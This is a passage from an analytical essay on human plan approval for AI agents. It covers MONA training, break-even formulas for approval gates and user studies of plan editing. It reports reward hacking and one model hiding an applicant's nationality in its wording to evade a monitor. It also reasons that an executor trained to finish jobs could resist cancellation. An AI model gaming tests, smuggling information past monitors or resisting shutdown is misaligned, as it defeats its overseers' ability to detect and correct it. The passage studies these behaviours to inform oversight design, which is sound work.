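where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, gives this estimate without seeing what the step led to. Foresight then comes from the overseer, and a step earns nothing extra for later benefits that the overseer couldn't foresee. MONA approves individual steps during training, while plan approval happens when the system is at work, but both depend on whether a plan seems good to a reviewer before anyone knows how it turns out.

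In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward if they were correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, so it earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward and wrote better code. The setting was rather artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

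In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its wording without the monitor noticing, and it scored higher than it could have honestly. The MONA-trained model scored roughly as high as an honest model could.

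MONA removes the reward for planning a hack across several steps, but it does nothing to prevent a single harmful step that looks good, and the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. A model that acquired a bad goal in some other way could also still pursue it.

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Their example is Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that baffled top players until the game was over. An overseer judging by foresight would probably have discouraged it. Discouraging it would have been a pure loss, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure of success is faulty, a baffling strategy may be brilliant or may exploit the fault, and people can't always tell which. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the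 systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking at that time.

The overseer must also judge plans without the most useful evidence, how earlier plans turned out. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen model finished the loan task, the hidden use of nationality came back.

Overseers will make mistakes in practice, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test how such mistakes affect the results. In a small simulated grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score twice. In DeepMind's released data, ordinary training led to double scoring in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples. In his best run, the agent never scored twice, but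 it did what it should in only 11.9 per cent of cases and otherwise mostly failed at the task.

Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he attributes the failures to too little training. We therefore can't use the very large loss seen here under imperfect approval to estimate what a well-trained agent would lose.

### Whether replanning needs a lasting goal

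No list of approved steps will complete a job that lasts for weeks and meets a new obstacle every day. Something has to keep track of the job's purpose, notice when a step no longer helps and find another way. One could object that a system which does this reliably, whatever the obstacle, is pursuing a goal of its own, and that a person who wants to stop it is another obstacle to that goal. The approval gate would then not separate planning from execution in practice.

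In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky made a related argument about systems that only answer questions. He wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it must choose what to learn and which of countless possible answers to consider. Executing a long job involves many more such choices.

Replanning is worth having. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects evidence from statistics that methods which adapt to results can do much better than fixed ones. For example, a trial that can stop as soon as its results are clear often needs only a fraction of the data that a fixed trial needs. A result about queues suggests that even a little choice may help a lot. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest delays compared with joining one at random, and looking at three or more adds little. Queues aren't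 plans, but it would be useful to know whether a few chances to replan capture most of the benefit in other kinds of work.

Replanning does not require the goal to be inside the executor. When the retailer's copy fails on the all-zero dates, ordinary software can pause it and record the rejected rows. The software can then send the written objective, the approved plan and the record of what happened to a stateless planner, a model that keeps no memory between calls. The planner proposes ways to continue, the engineer chooses one, and the executor resumes. If another obstacle appears on Thursday, a new call starts from the updated documents. Throughout the job, the objective is kept in a text that the engineer can read and change.

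Karnofsky suggested something similar for a tool that needs more information. The tool would recommend what data to collect and why, and people could let it skip review of particular steps once those steps had proved reliable.

The MONA experiments give this some support. Farquhar and colleagues point out that systems trained to look only one step ahead can still behave sensibly over longer stretches, just as a language model trained to predict the next word fragment can write coherent paragraphs. Sensible long-range behaviour therefore doesn't always require training on long-range results. But the language-model tasks in these experiments had only two steps, far fewer than several weeks of work would involve.

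The objection is clearly right that the executor needs local discretion. If the connection drops while it is copying the orders, it should reconnect and carry on without waking anyone. But for this it needs only a limited goal, such as copying this table by midnight within the budget, and not a lasting top-level goal, such as getting the shop onto PostgreSQL whatever happens.

If the engineer cancels the migration halfway, an executor with only the local goal no longer has a task. An executor that was rewarded in training for completing migrations would have a reason to avoid cancellation.

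An executor may still need to know the larger purpose to use its discretion well, as with the zero dates. Knowing why the work matters is different from being determined to finish it, though the difference may not be visible until someone tries to stop the work.

A stateless planner has weaknesses of its own. It can lose anything the record leaves out, such as why the engineer rejected an option last week, and may propose that option again. The record can also carry information that people don't notice. In the loan experiment, the summary was the only link between the two steps, and the model still used it to pass on information that the monitor missed. A lack of memory also doesn't limit how far ahead a planner looks, since a single call could produce a ten-year plan. Bengio and colleagues, who accept that many human tasks require agency, suggest limiting the planning horizon, the domain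 of knowledge and the range of actions.

Plan approval is weakest when software calls the planner again after every setback and approves whatever it proposes. No single component has a lasting goal, but the loop as a whole keeps working towards the written objective until something stops it. If a person has to approve each new plan, they can ask each time whether the objective still makes sense.

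### Competition from systems that act

Even if an approval step makes a system safer, a company may remove it to keep up with rivals. Gwern argues that customers don't really want advice. They use Google Maps to reach a destination, and they would rather not do the driving. As the machine gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. If review takes half the time, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace.

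The person may also contribute less as the machine improves. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, in his account, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

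Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster, because an agent can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and how long to think. His short proof is that an agent can always behave like a tool by only reporting, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also compares the systems only after they have learned, so it leaves out any damage the agent does while learning.

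A commenter on the essay doubted that learning from action would matter much, because translation programs and self-driving cars learn mostly from enormous datasets that companies gather from many users, and one system's own experience adds little to these. That objection looks weaker now that developers increasingly train language models by multi-step reinforcement learning, as Farquhar and colleagues describe. But a company can let a model act in simulated environments during training and still put an approval gate in the product. The argument about intelligence therefore applies mainly to training, while the argument about speed applies directly to the gate.

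People may stop requiring approval without deliberately deciding to. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described writing programs that answer a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. He called this a natural progression. He also said that learning to do it safely had taken long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

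Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals. He replied that people generally already consider it extremely dangerous to let a computer act before they are very sure of it. He argued that a developer who ignored this danger to move faster would also ignore any theory of safe goals, since applying one would slow the project down too. As a remedy, he proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

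For ordinary businesses, the best reply is that mistakes cost money as well. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital to show why fast traders can't have many people in the loop, because losses mount before anyone can work out what went wrong. The same example also shows the losses a firm can suffer without people in the loop. He accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to remain.

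A simplified calculation shows when a company would keep the gate for its own sake. Let p be the chance that a plan contains a serious fault, d the detection rate, meaning the share of such faults a reviewer stops, L the loss the company would bear from one, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. The review pays for itself if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one plan in a hundred has a serious fault, the reviewer catches half of these faults, and each missed fault costs $20,000. A review then saves $100 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs $60. But if customers bear three quarters of the loss, the review saves the company only $25, which gives the company a reason to drop it even though the company and its customers together would be better off keeping it. Liability law can make the company take the other $75 into account, and so can customers who leave after a bad experience.

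Both work less well for very rare and very large losses. A competitor that skips the review saves $60 on every job, and in 199 jobs out of 200 the review wouldn't have stopped anything, so the competitor can look like the better-run company for years. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over is no worse for it financially than one that would bankrupt it once.

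## The time cost of approval, worked through with numbers

A company can also work out whether an approval gate is worth having in hours instead of dollars. The gate takes time on every job but saves time only when the plan is bad and the reviewer notices. The figures in the worked example are illustrative, not measured.

### When a gate saves time

Let w be the wait before the reviewer opens the plan, r the time she takes to read it, and k the number of re-approvals after the first approval. The gate then takes (1 + k) × (w + r) in all. Let p be the chance that the first plan is seriously wrong, d the detection rate, and R the hours of rework a bad plan causes if nobody stops it. Approval saves time on average when

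p × d × R > (1 + k) × (w + r).

Suppose three plans in ten are seriously wrong, the reviewer stops half of these, and each one she misses wastes four hours. Review then saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes, per job. It saves four hours in 15 jobs out of 100 and nothing in the other 85. If waiting and reading take 15 minutes together, the net saving depends on how often the plan changes.

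| Re-approvals | Time spent on approval | Net result if a bad plan costs 4 hours | Net result if a bad plan costs 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | saves 21 minutes | loses 6 minutes |
| 1 | 30 minutes | saves 6 minutes | loses 21 minutes |
| 2 | 45 minutes | loses 9 minutes | loses 36 minutes |
| 3 | 60 minutes | loses 24 minutes | loses 51 minutes |

The last column applies if the agent becomes four times faster, so redoing the work takes one hour. Review then saves only 9 minutes on average, and even a single approval takes more time than it saves. This assumes the agent does all the rework. If two of the original four hours were the engineer's own time, R would fall only to two and a half hours, and a single approval would still save time overall.

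The detection rate matters just as much. With four hours at stake and one re-approval, the reviewer has to stop at least 42 per cent of bad plans for the gate to break even. With three re-approvals, the minimum rises to 83 per cent.

A delay of 15 minutes also assumes that a reviewer is close at hand. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) measured how long coding agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) took to be merged into the shared code. Accepted requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. At that delay, an approval would save time only if a bad plan wasted almost 15 hours. The comparison is rough, because these requests contained finished code and some of the comments came from bots. More than half of all accepted requests were merged within six minutes, which probably left little time for anyone to read them.

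### Longer jobs and faster agents

Open-ended work raises k because more of the plan depends on things nobody knows at the start. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason to expect k to grow in proportion to the length of the job. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, a 100-step job succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time. To keep every stretch between checks at least 80 per cent reliable, a person would have to check after every 22 steps, or after every four if each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Liang adds that people doing exploratory work find out what they want by reacting to what the agent produces, so they have to stay involved throughout.

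The proportional growth follows from the model's assumptions, as Liang admits, and an agent that learned during the job could violate them. In the model, a more reliable agent also needs far fewer checks. But such an agent writes fewer bad plans too, and if p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, review saves 12 minutes instead of 36. Better agents therefore make the gate more worthwhile only if the number of re-approvals falls faster than the time lost to bad plans.

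Faster agents also make review a larger share of the total time, as Gwern points out. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times faster. Suppose an agent works for four hours and approval takes 30 minutes, or 11 per cent of the total. If the agent becomes four times faster, the job takes 90 minutes, so it is only three times faster, and approval takes up a third of it. If the agent becomes sixteen times faster, the job takes 45 minutes and approval takes up two thirds. Even an instant agent couldn't make the job more than nine times faster.

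Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the company produces more code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post that applies Amdahl's law to a study of coding tools, reports that one kind of agent made developers 2.09 times faster at writing code but only 1.20 times faster at releasing it. The post estimates that only about a third of the process had sped up, so even instant coding would make releases only about 1.5 times faster. Approval is only part of the remaining two thirds, which also includes work such as testing.

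Adding more agents doesn't remove a step that everything else has to wait for. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of models and found that extra members barely sped them up on tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another.

### Irreversible harm

Some mistakes cost more than rework. Let v be the value of an hour, q the chance that a plan would do irreversible harm, and H the cost of that harm. If the reviewer is equally good at spotting both kinds of fault, the gate is worth having when

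(v × p × d × R) + (q × d × H) > v × (1 + k) × (w + r).

With three re-approvals, the retailer's gate loses 24 minutes per job, or $40 at $100 an hour. But if one plan in 500 would send customers' data to an outside service and cost the company $50,000, and the reviewer stops half of these plans, she saves $50 per job on average, so the gate is worth having.

If only one plan in 1,000 would do this, she saves $25 and the gate isn't worth having. No retailer runs enough migrations to tell from its own records which of these two rates is right. For rare and serious harm, someone therefore has to estimate q by judgment, and the formula mainly shows how much the decision depends on that estimate.

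### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers introduce errors as well as catching them. If the engineer spoils one good plan in twenty, and each also leads to four hours of rework, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.05 × 240 = 8.4 minutes per job, more than the six minutes a gate with one re-approval saves. She may also improve plans that were already adequate, as she did by moving the closure to Tuesday. The formula leaves out this benefit because the sales she saved on Sunday aren't rework.

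The formula measures how long the job takes, but not how much of the reviewer's time it takes up. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) predicts that people will start an agent, do other work and switch back when it needs them. If the engineer needs ten minutes to get back into her other work after each interruption, she loses 20 minutes over two approvals, on top of the time she spends reading, though those 20 minutes don't delay the migration.

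Waiting can also do less harm than the formula assumes. If nobody needs the result before Tuesday, 15 idle minutes on Monday don't matter. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), slow responses were a critical obstacle for only 14.8 per cent of deployed agents. The survey covered the agents' own speed, not approval delays, but the answers suggest that many agents work with nobody waiting.

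### Deciding more in advance

Approving responses to later events in advance, as Drexler suggests, lowers k but raises r. Suppose writing these branches into the plan adds five minutes to the first reading and covers two of the three surprises that would otherwise need re-approval. Approval then takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes instead of 60, which makes the gate just about worth the time.

In return, the engineer has to decide with less information. Setting aside rejected orders is sensible if the copy rejects a few thousand out of a million, but not if it rejects a third of them. She could tell the executor to stop if more than one order in a hundred fails. The plan would then need re-approval, but only in the case she would most want to review.

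She can also approve a range of permitted actions instead of a list of steps. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call this a "behavioral envelope". One of their samples lets a coordinating agent start up to three researcher agents, limits the whole run to one dollar and three minutes, and requires a person's approval before any agent writes a note. Software outside the agents checks each action against these limits and can check whether an earlier approval covers it. Widening the envelope requires separate authorization.

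The agent can change its plan within the range without re-approval, so k falls. The automatic checks take almost no time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) measured them at under ten microseconds each, while an agent's action typically takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds.

But the engineer no longer reviews the executor's judgment within the range. Luo and Leon-Garcia acknowledge that an application can stay inside its envelope and still do its job badly. The executor could replace the all-zero dates with guesses, using only the write access the engineer has already granted.

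### Asking about fewer changes

The break-even formula counts the cost of each re-approval but no benefit from it. In practice a changed plan can also be wrong, and a reviewer can catch that. A particular re-approval saves time when

p′ × d × R′ > w + r,

where p′ is the chance that the change is wrong and R′ is the rework it would cause. With a 15-minute delay and a detection rate of one half, p′ × R′ has to exceed 30 minutes. Suppose the executor wants to copy the tables in a different order, which has a 5 per cent chance of causing an hour's rework. The expected rework is 3 minutes, so asking isn't worth it. If its choice of dates for several thousand orders has a 40 per cent chance of causing three hours' rework, the expected rework is 72 minutes and it should ask. Asking only about consequential changes lowers k and, if someone sorts the changes correctly, gives up very little.

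Deciding which actions need approval is difficult. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering whether the action is reversible, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is, what the action costs and whether it is new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fast path for actions already known to be good and a slow path, possibly with human confirmation, for new or risky ones. It describes how to choose between the paths as an open research problem.

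*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a similar choice, in which a robot that has failed can either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or ask a person first. If its diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 and asking 5.4, so it should ask. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point is 59 per cent, but it falls to 24 per cent if asking costs twice as much, and the robot should then act even on some diagnoses that are probably wrong. To use this calculation, the robot must know how often it is right. An overconfident robot would skip questions it should have asked.

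### Waiting less

An agent can keep working while it waits for approval, which shortens the delay without weakening the review. While the engineer thinks about the all-zero dates, the executor can copy the product tables, which don't depend on her answer. If she takes 15 minutes and the executor has 10 minutes of such work, the job is delayed by only 5 minutes.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that having other work to do can change when an agent should ask for missing information. An agent with nothing else to do may be better off searching its records first, because it might not need the person at all. If it has other work, it may do better to ask at once and work while it waits. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent when the agent has one extra unit of work. The job finishes sooner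 partly because the agent takes up more of the person's time.

If the agent has no independent work left, it can provisionally start on its proposed plan before anyone approves it. On a spare server, the worst result is usually some wasted work, but starting before approval is unsuitable for steps that can't be undone.

One person can also supervise several agents. This makes fuller use of the reviewer but raises w for each job, because plans have to queue. If plans arrive at random and reading times vary around an average of five minutes, the simplest textbook queueing model gives an average wait in the queue of five minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, and 45 minutes when she is busy 90% of the time.

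The order in which she answers also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no priority score based on each task alone always gives the best order. In their example, one agent has an urgent question but will probably find the answer in its records, and another has a less urgent question that its records probably can't answer. If only these two are waiting, she should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent also needs an answer that only she can give, she should start with the less urgent of the first two questions, because the agent with the urgent one will probably find the answer itself, leaving her free to help the third.

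They also tested a rule that accounts for how much any two questions would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules. But their model assumes that the person always answers correctly, however many questions she gets.

Real reviewers may read less when the queue grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of requests that received a substantive human review fell from 39 to 21 per cent, approvals without comment roughly doubled, and the company moved much of the reviewing to software.

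The company limited the growth of w by cutting r, and it probably also lowered d. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues caution that such measures miss defects and maintenance problems.

### Review by another model

Having another model review the plan instead of a human can cut both the wait and the reading time. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the coding agent and the reviewer were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. It had no matching human reviews to compare these with. If waiting and reading together took two minutes, an AI reviewer would break even by stopping only 22 per cent of bad plans, even with the faster agent and one re-approval.

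The machine's detection rate is uncertain, though, and it may miss the same faults as the planner. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for enforcing limits on agents, calls checks by a language model suspect because they share the unpredictability they are supposed to limit. Shavit and colleagues warn that a malicious instruction that hijacks an agent could also hijack the model monitoring it, and that using the same model for both jobs could double the computing cost. A machine reviewer also can't account for which night the shop is busy unless someone has supplied that information.

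A company could instead have a model read every plan and send only doubtful ones to the engineer. Suppose the model takes two minutes and flags 30 per cent of all plans, including 60 per cent of the bad ones, and the engineer stops half of the bad plans she sees. Each approval then takes an average of 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.5 minutes. The combined detection rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so with four hours at stake, review saves 21.6 minutes before subtracting the time it takes. If the plan never changes, the net saving is about 15 minutes, compared with 21 if the engineer reads every plan. With one re-approval, it is about 9 minutes, compared with 6. Filtering therefore becomes more attractive the more often plans change, but the engineer never sees 40 per cent of the bad ones.

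## Experiments in which people edit and approve an agent's plan

The worked examples assumed a reviewer who stops half of all bad plans and spoils one good plan in twenty. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on both rates, and its results are less favorable to plan approval than those assumptions. Other studies have found that agents succeed much more often with human help, but in most of them the people also knew something the agent didn't.

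### Who controls the plan and who controls the execution

Gaole He and colleagues analysed the work of 248 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The tasks were to make two currency trades, pay off a credit card, book a television repair, set some alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. The agent worked in a simulation and moved no real money.

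The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 60 to 64 people in each of four groups. Two groups could edit the agent's plan before it ran, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the other two had to accept the plan as it was. Within each pair, one group let the agent carry out the plan by itself, and the other checked every action and could let it proceed, comment on it or replace it. The group that edited the plan and then left the agent alone is the closest to plan approval.

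The researchers used three main measures:

- Plan quality ran from 1, for a plan that didn't cover the request, to 5, for one that covered everything with all the necessary details.
- Execution accuracy was the share of runs that ended in the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as a second flight search, didn't count against a run.
- Calibrated trust was the share of people whose trust fitted the facts. For plans, this meant trusting a plan that scored 5 or distrusting one that scored lower. For execution, it meant trusting a correct result or distrusting a wrong one.

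Three of the tasks came with a faulty plan and three with a correct one. Editing lowered average plan quality slightly, from 3.8 in both groups that couldn't edit to 3.6 and 3.7 in the groups that could. Execution accuracy varied much more between tasks than between groups.

| Task | Original plan | Fully automatic | People check actions | People edit the plan | People do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
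| Currency trades | faulty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Credit card | faulty | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Television repair | faulty | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Alarms | correct | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Flights | correct | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The group closest to plan approval had the lowest average, though the differences between the averages weren't statistically significant. Editing had a significant effect on only two tasks, and the two effects were in opposite directions.

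Editing helped with the currency trades, where the plan was structured wrongly. This agent took exactly one action for each main step, and the plan put both trades under one main step, so the agent made the first trade but not the second. Splitting the step in two fixed this. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but even when people could edit the plan, only about one run in eight or ten succeeded.

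Editing made results worse on the alarm task, where the plan was already correct. When people edited the plan and let the agent run, average plan quality fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75. Across all tasks, people used the delete-step button 394 times, the add-step button 183 times and the split-step button 126 times.

For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. People couldn't have seen this mistake by reading the plan, and editing the plan made no difference. People who checked the agent's actions could correct the choice, and accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.23.

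He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. They base this partly on a second analysis that excludes every case in which editing made the plan worse. That is a reasonable way to study execution separately, but it leaves out one of the drawbacks of letting people edit, which raises the average for full involvement from 0.56 to 0.58. The full data are better for judging whether an approval step is worth having.

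### Plausible plans and the cost of reading them

People trusted most plans, including the faulty ones. In the groups that couldn't edit, everyone saw the same plans, so calibrated trust on a faulty plan is the share of people who doubted it. That share ranged from 3 to 21 per cent and averaged about 13 per cent. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

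The 13 per cent isn't strictly a detection rate, because these people had no button for rejecting a plan and were giving an opinion. The measure is also harsh. The credit card plan was faulty by the researchers' standard, but the agent still got the right result in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs, so trusting it wasn't foolish.

We can still apply these numbers to the earlier example, where three plans in ten are bad and each failure wastes four hours. A reviewer who stops 13 per cent of the bad plans saves about 9 minutes per job. On the three tasks with correct plans, editing lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points on average when the agent then ran alone. If a reviewer spoils one good plan in ten, she adds about 17 minutes per job, so the gate loses time overall even if she reads instantly. An engineer reviewing her own migration would probably do better than a stranger who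 earns a five-pence bonus for each good plan. But spoiling good plans can matter as much as missing bad ones, especially once most plans are good.

Being involved was also more work. People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. Checking actions significantly affected ratings of effort and of how well people thought they had done. People who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and those who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Calibrated trust was about the same in all four groups, although lower confidence could in principle have made people more careful.

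The researchers expected the study to take each person 30 minutes. People who edited plans and checked actions took longer, so the researchers paid them for another 10 minutes. That is less than two minutes for each of the six tasks, but it is an allowance for pay, not a measured duration.

### What an old model and short tasks can't tell us

GPT-3.5-turbo was weak at executing plans. Even with a plan that scored 5, about a third of the runs went wrong. In nearly half of these failures it got a detail of an action wrong, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid action. The fault in the currency plan also depended on the rule that each step could contain only one action. A current coding agent can make two trades in one step, and it can usually read an error message and try again.

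It is unclear whether a stronger model would make plan approval look better or worse. It would write fewer bad plans, so reviewers would have fewer faults to catch and more good plans that their edits could make worse. The remaining faults would probably be harder to see. But a stronger model might detect that a reviewer had deleted a necessary step, and restore it or ask about it, which would reduce the damage from bad edits.

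Each task needed only a few actions, and the researchers knew the right result beforehand. Nothing unexpected happened in the simulated bank or airline. Once execution had started, participants could not change the plan, even if they realized that it was missing a step, so the experiment did not test re-approval. One participant wrote that the natural approach would have been to plan, test, observe and go back to planning.

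All three faulty plans were also for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people read a plan more carefully when more is at stake.

### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which a leading agent writes a plan and other agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The user can edit the plan and has to accept it before work starts. If the leading agent later decides it needs a new plan, the user has to approve that one too.

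They tested it on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions take several steps of research or calculation. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and another language model played the user.

- With no user, the agents answered 30.3 per cent correctly.
- With a simulated user running on o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, they answered 42.6 per cent correctly.
- With a simulated user running on the same GPT-4o but holding side information about each question, they answered 51.9 per cent correctly.

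The side information included a human-written plan for answering the question. The researchers told the simulated user to guide the agents without revealing the answer, and found that it did so in all but 6 per cent of the tasks where the agents gave a final answer.

The simulated user could comment on the plan, respond when the agents got stuck and asked for help, and give its own final answer if the agents gave none. In the side-information test, the agents asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, but the final answer came from the simulated user in 18 per cent. These substitute answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained in total. Mozannar and colleagues didn't test plan approval alone, so we can't say how much of the remaining gain came from a better plan.

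The test with the stronger model has a similar problem. With o4-mini running the agents and no user, Magentic-UI scored 42.5 per cent on a different set of GAIA questions. The sets aren't directly comparable, but using the stronger model as the reviewer seems to have achieved roughly what using it to run the agents would have.

Because the agents rarely asked for help, the researchers describe the gains as coming at a fraction of the cost of people doing the tasks themselves. But the simulated user read each plan in seconds, so the tests don't measure how long a person would take or how long the agents would wait. In separate tests without a user, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9 per cent of tasks on WebGames, a set of short web puzzles. With a person present, about half of these puzzles would have needed at least one re-approval.

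Twelve real people also used Magentic-UI for an hour each. There was no comparison group, so the sessions show how people used the plans but not how much the plans helped. Seven of the twelve edited plans to add personal preferences, and ten tried to change the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success. Eight complained about delays, mostly from the model and the software. Three found it excessive to have to approve plan changes they had requested themselves. A designer could remove that approval at almost no risk if the new plan contained only what the user had requested.

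*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), from a later Microsoft project, reports three studies, of 12 people each, on how well people check such an agent's work. The first has the same tasks and several of the same participant remarks as the earlier report, so it seems to draw on the same sessions and shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. It does add results, including those for a task that involved working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Even with a person editing the plan and watching the work, 10 of 12 attempts at this task ended with the wrong answer.

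In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people finished answers with different summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A plan also describes a process, so it may reassure people in the same way before the work begins.

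The third study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which is too little to draw conclusions from with 12 people, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A planner could still list its assumptions in the plan. If the retailer's plan had included "every order has a valid date", the engineer could have had someone check it before the rehearsal.

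### Collaborative Gym and Cocoa

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that worked alone with agents that could message a user and wait for replies. Both the user and the agent could act at any time, and the agent needed no approval to begin. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the user and had hidden information about each task, such as what the traveller wanted. Each task had about 100 cases, with a limit of 30 steps. When the agent and user finished a case together, the work was usually better than the agent's alone, but they finished less often, partly because agents ignored messages or repeated themselves. Shao and colleagues score quality only for finished work. Multiplying that score by the share of cases finished, which counts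 unfinished work as zero, changes how the two approaches compare. The table gives each result for the agent alone, followed by the best-performing type of collaborative agent.

| Model and task | Finished | Quality of finished work | Quality if unfinished work counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, travel | 87%, then 74% | 0.59, then 0.67 | 0.52, then 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, related work | 96%, then 97% | 0.58, then 0.66 | 0.56, then 0.64 |
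| GPT-4o, data analysis | 99%, then 89% | 0.41, then 0.43 | 0.40, then 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, travel | 99%, then 94% | 0.58, then 0.68 | 0.57, then 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, related work | 97%, then 90% | 0.62, then 0.74 | 0.60, then 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, data analysis | 100%, then 95% | 0.36, then 0.37 | 0.36, then 0.35 |

By this measure, the user's help was worthwhile with both models for related-work sections, with only one for travel, and with neither for data analysis. The step limit is artificial, but any deadline would have a similar effect.

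Real people did better, finishing all 150 sessions with a GPT-4o agent. There were 99 participants and 50 sessions for each task. Users preferred the joint result to the agent's solo result in 86 per cent of cases for travel, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for related work. The last figure is the least certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 53 to 79 per cent. The agent working alone had only the user's opening request, whereas the joint result also reflected everything the user said afterwards.

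The user and the agent together took an average of 42 actions and exchanged more than 500 words per session. These figures are the closest thing in the study to a measure of the user's effort, and they reflect far more activity than reading a plan and approving it.

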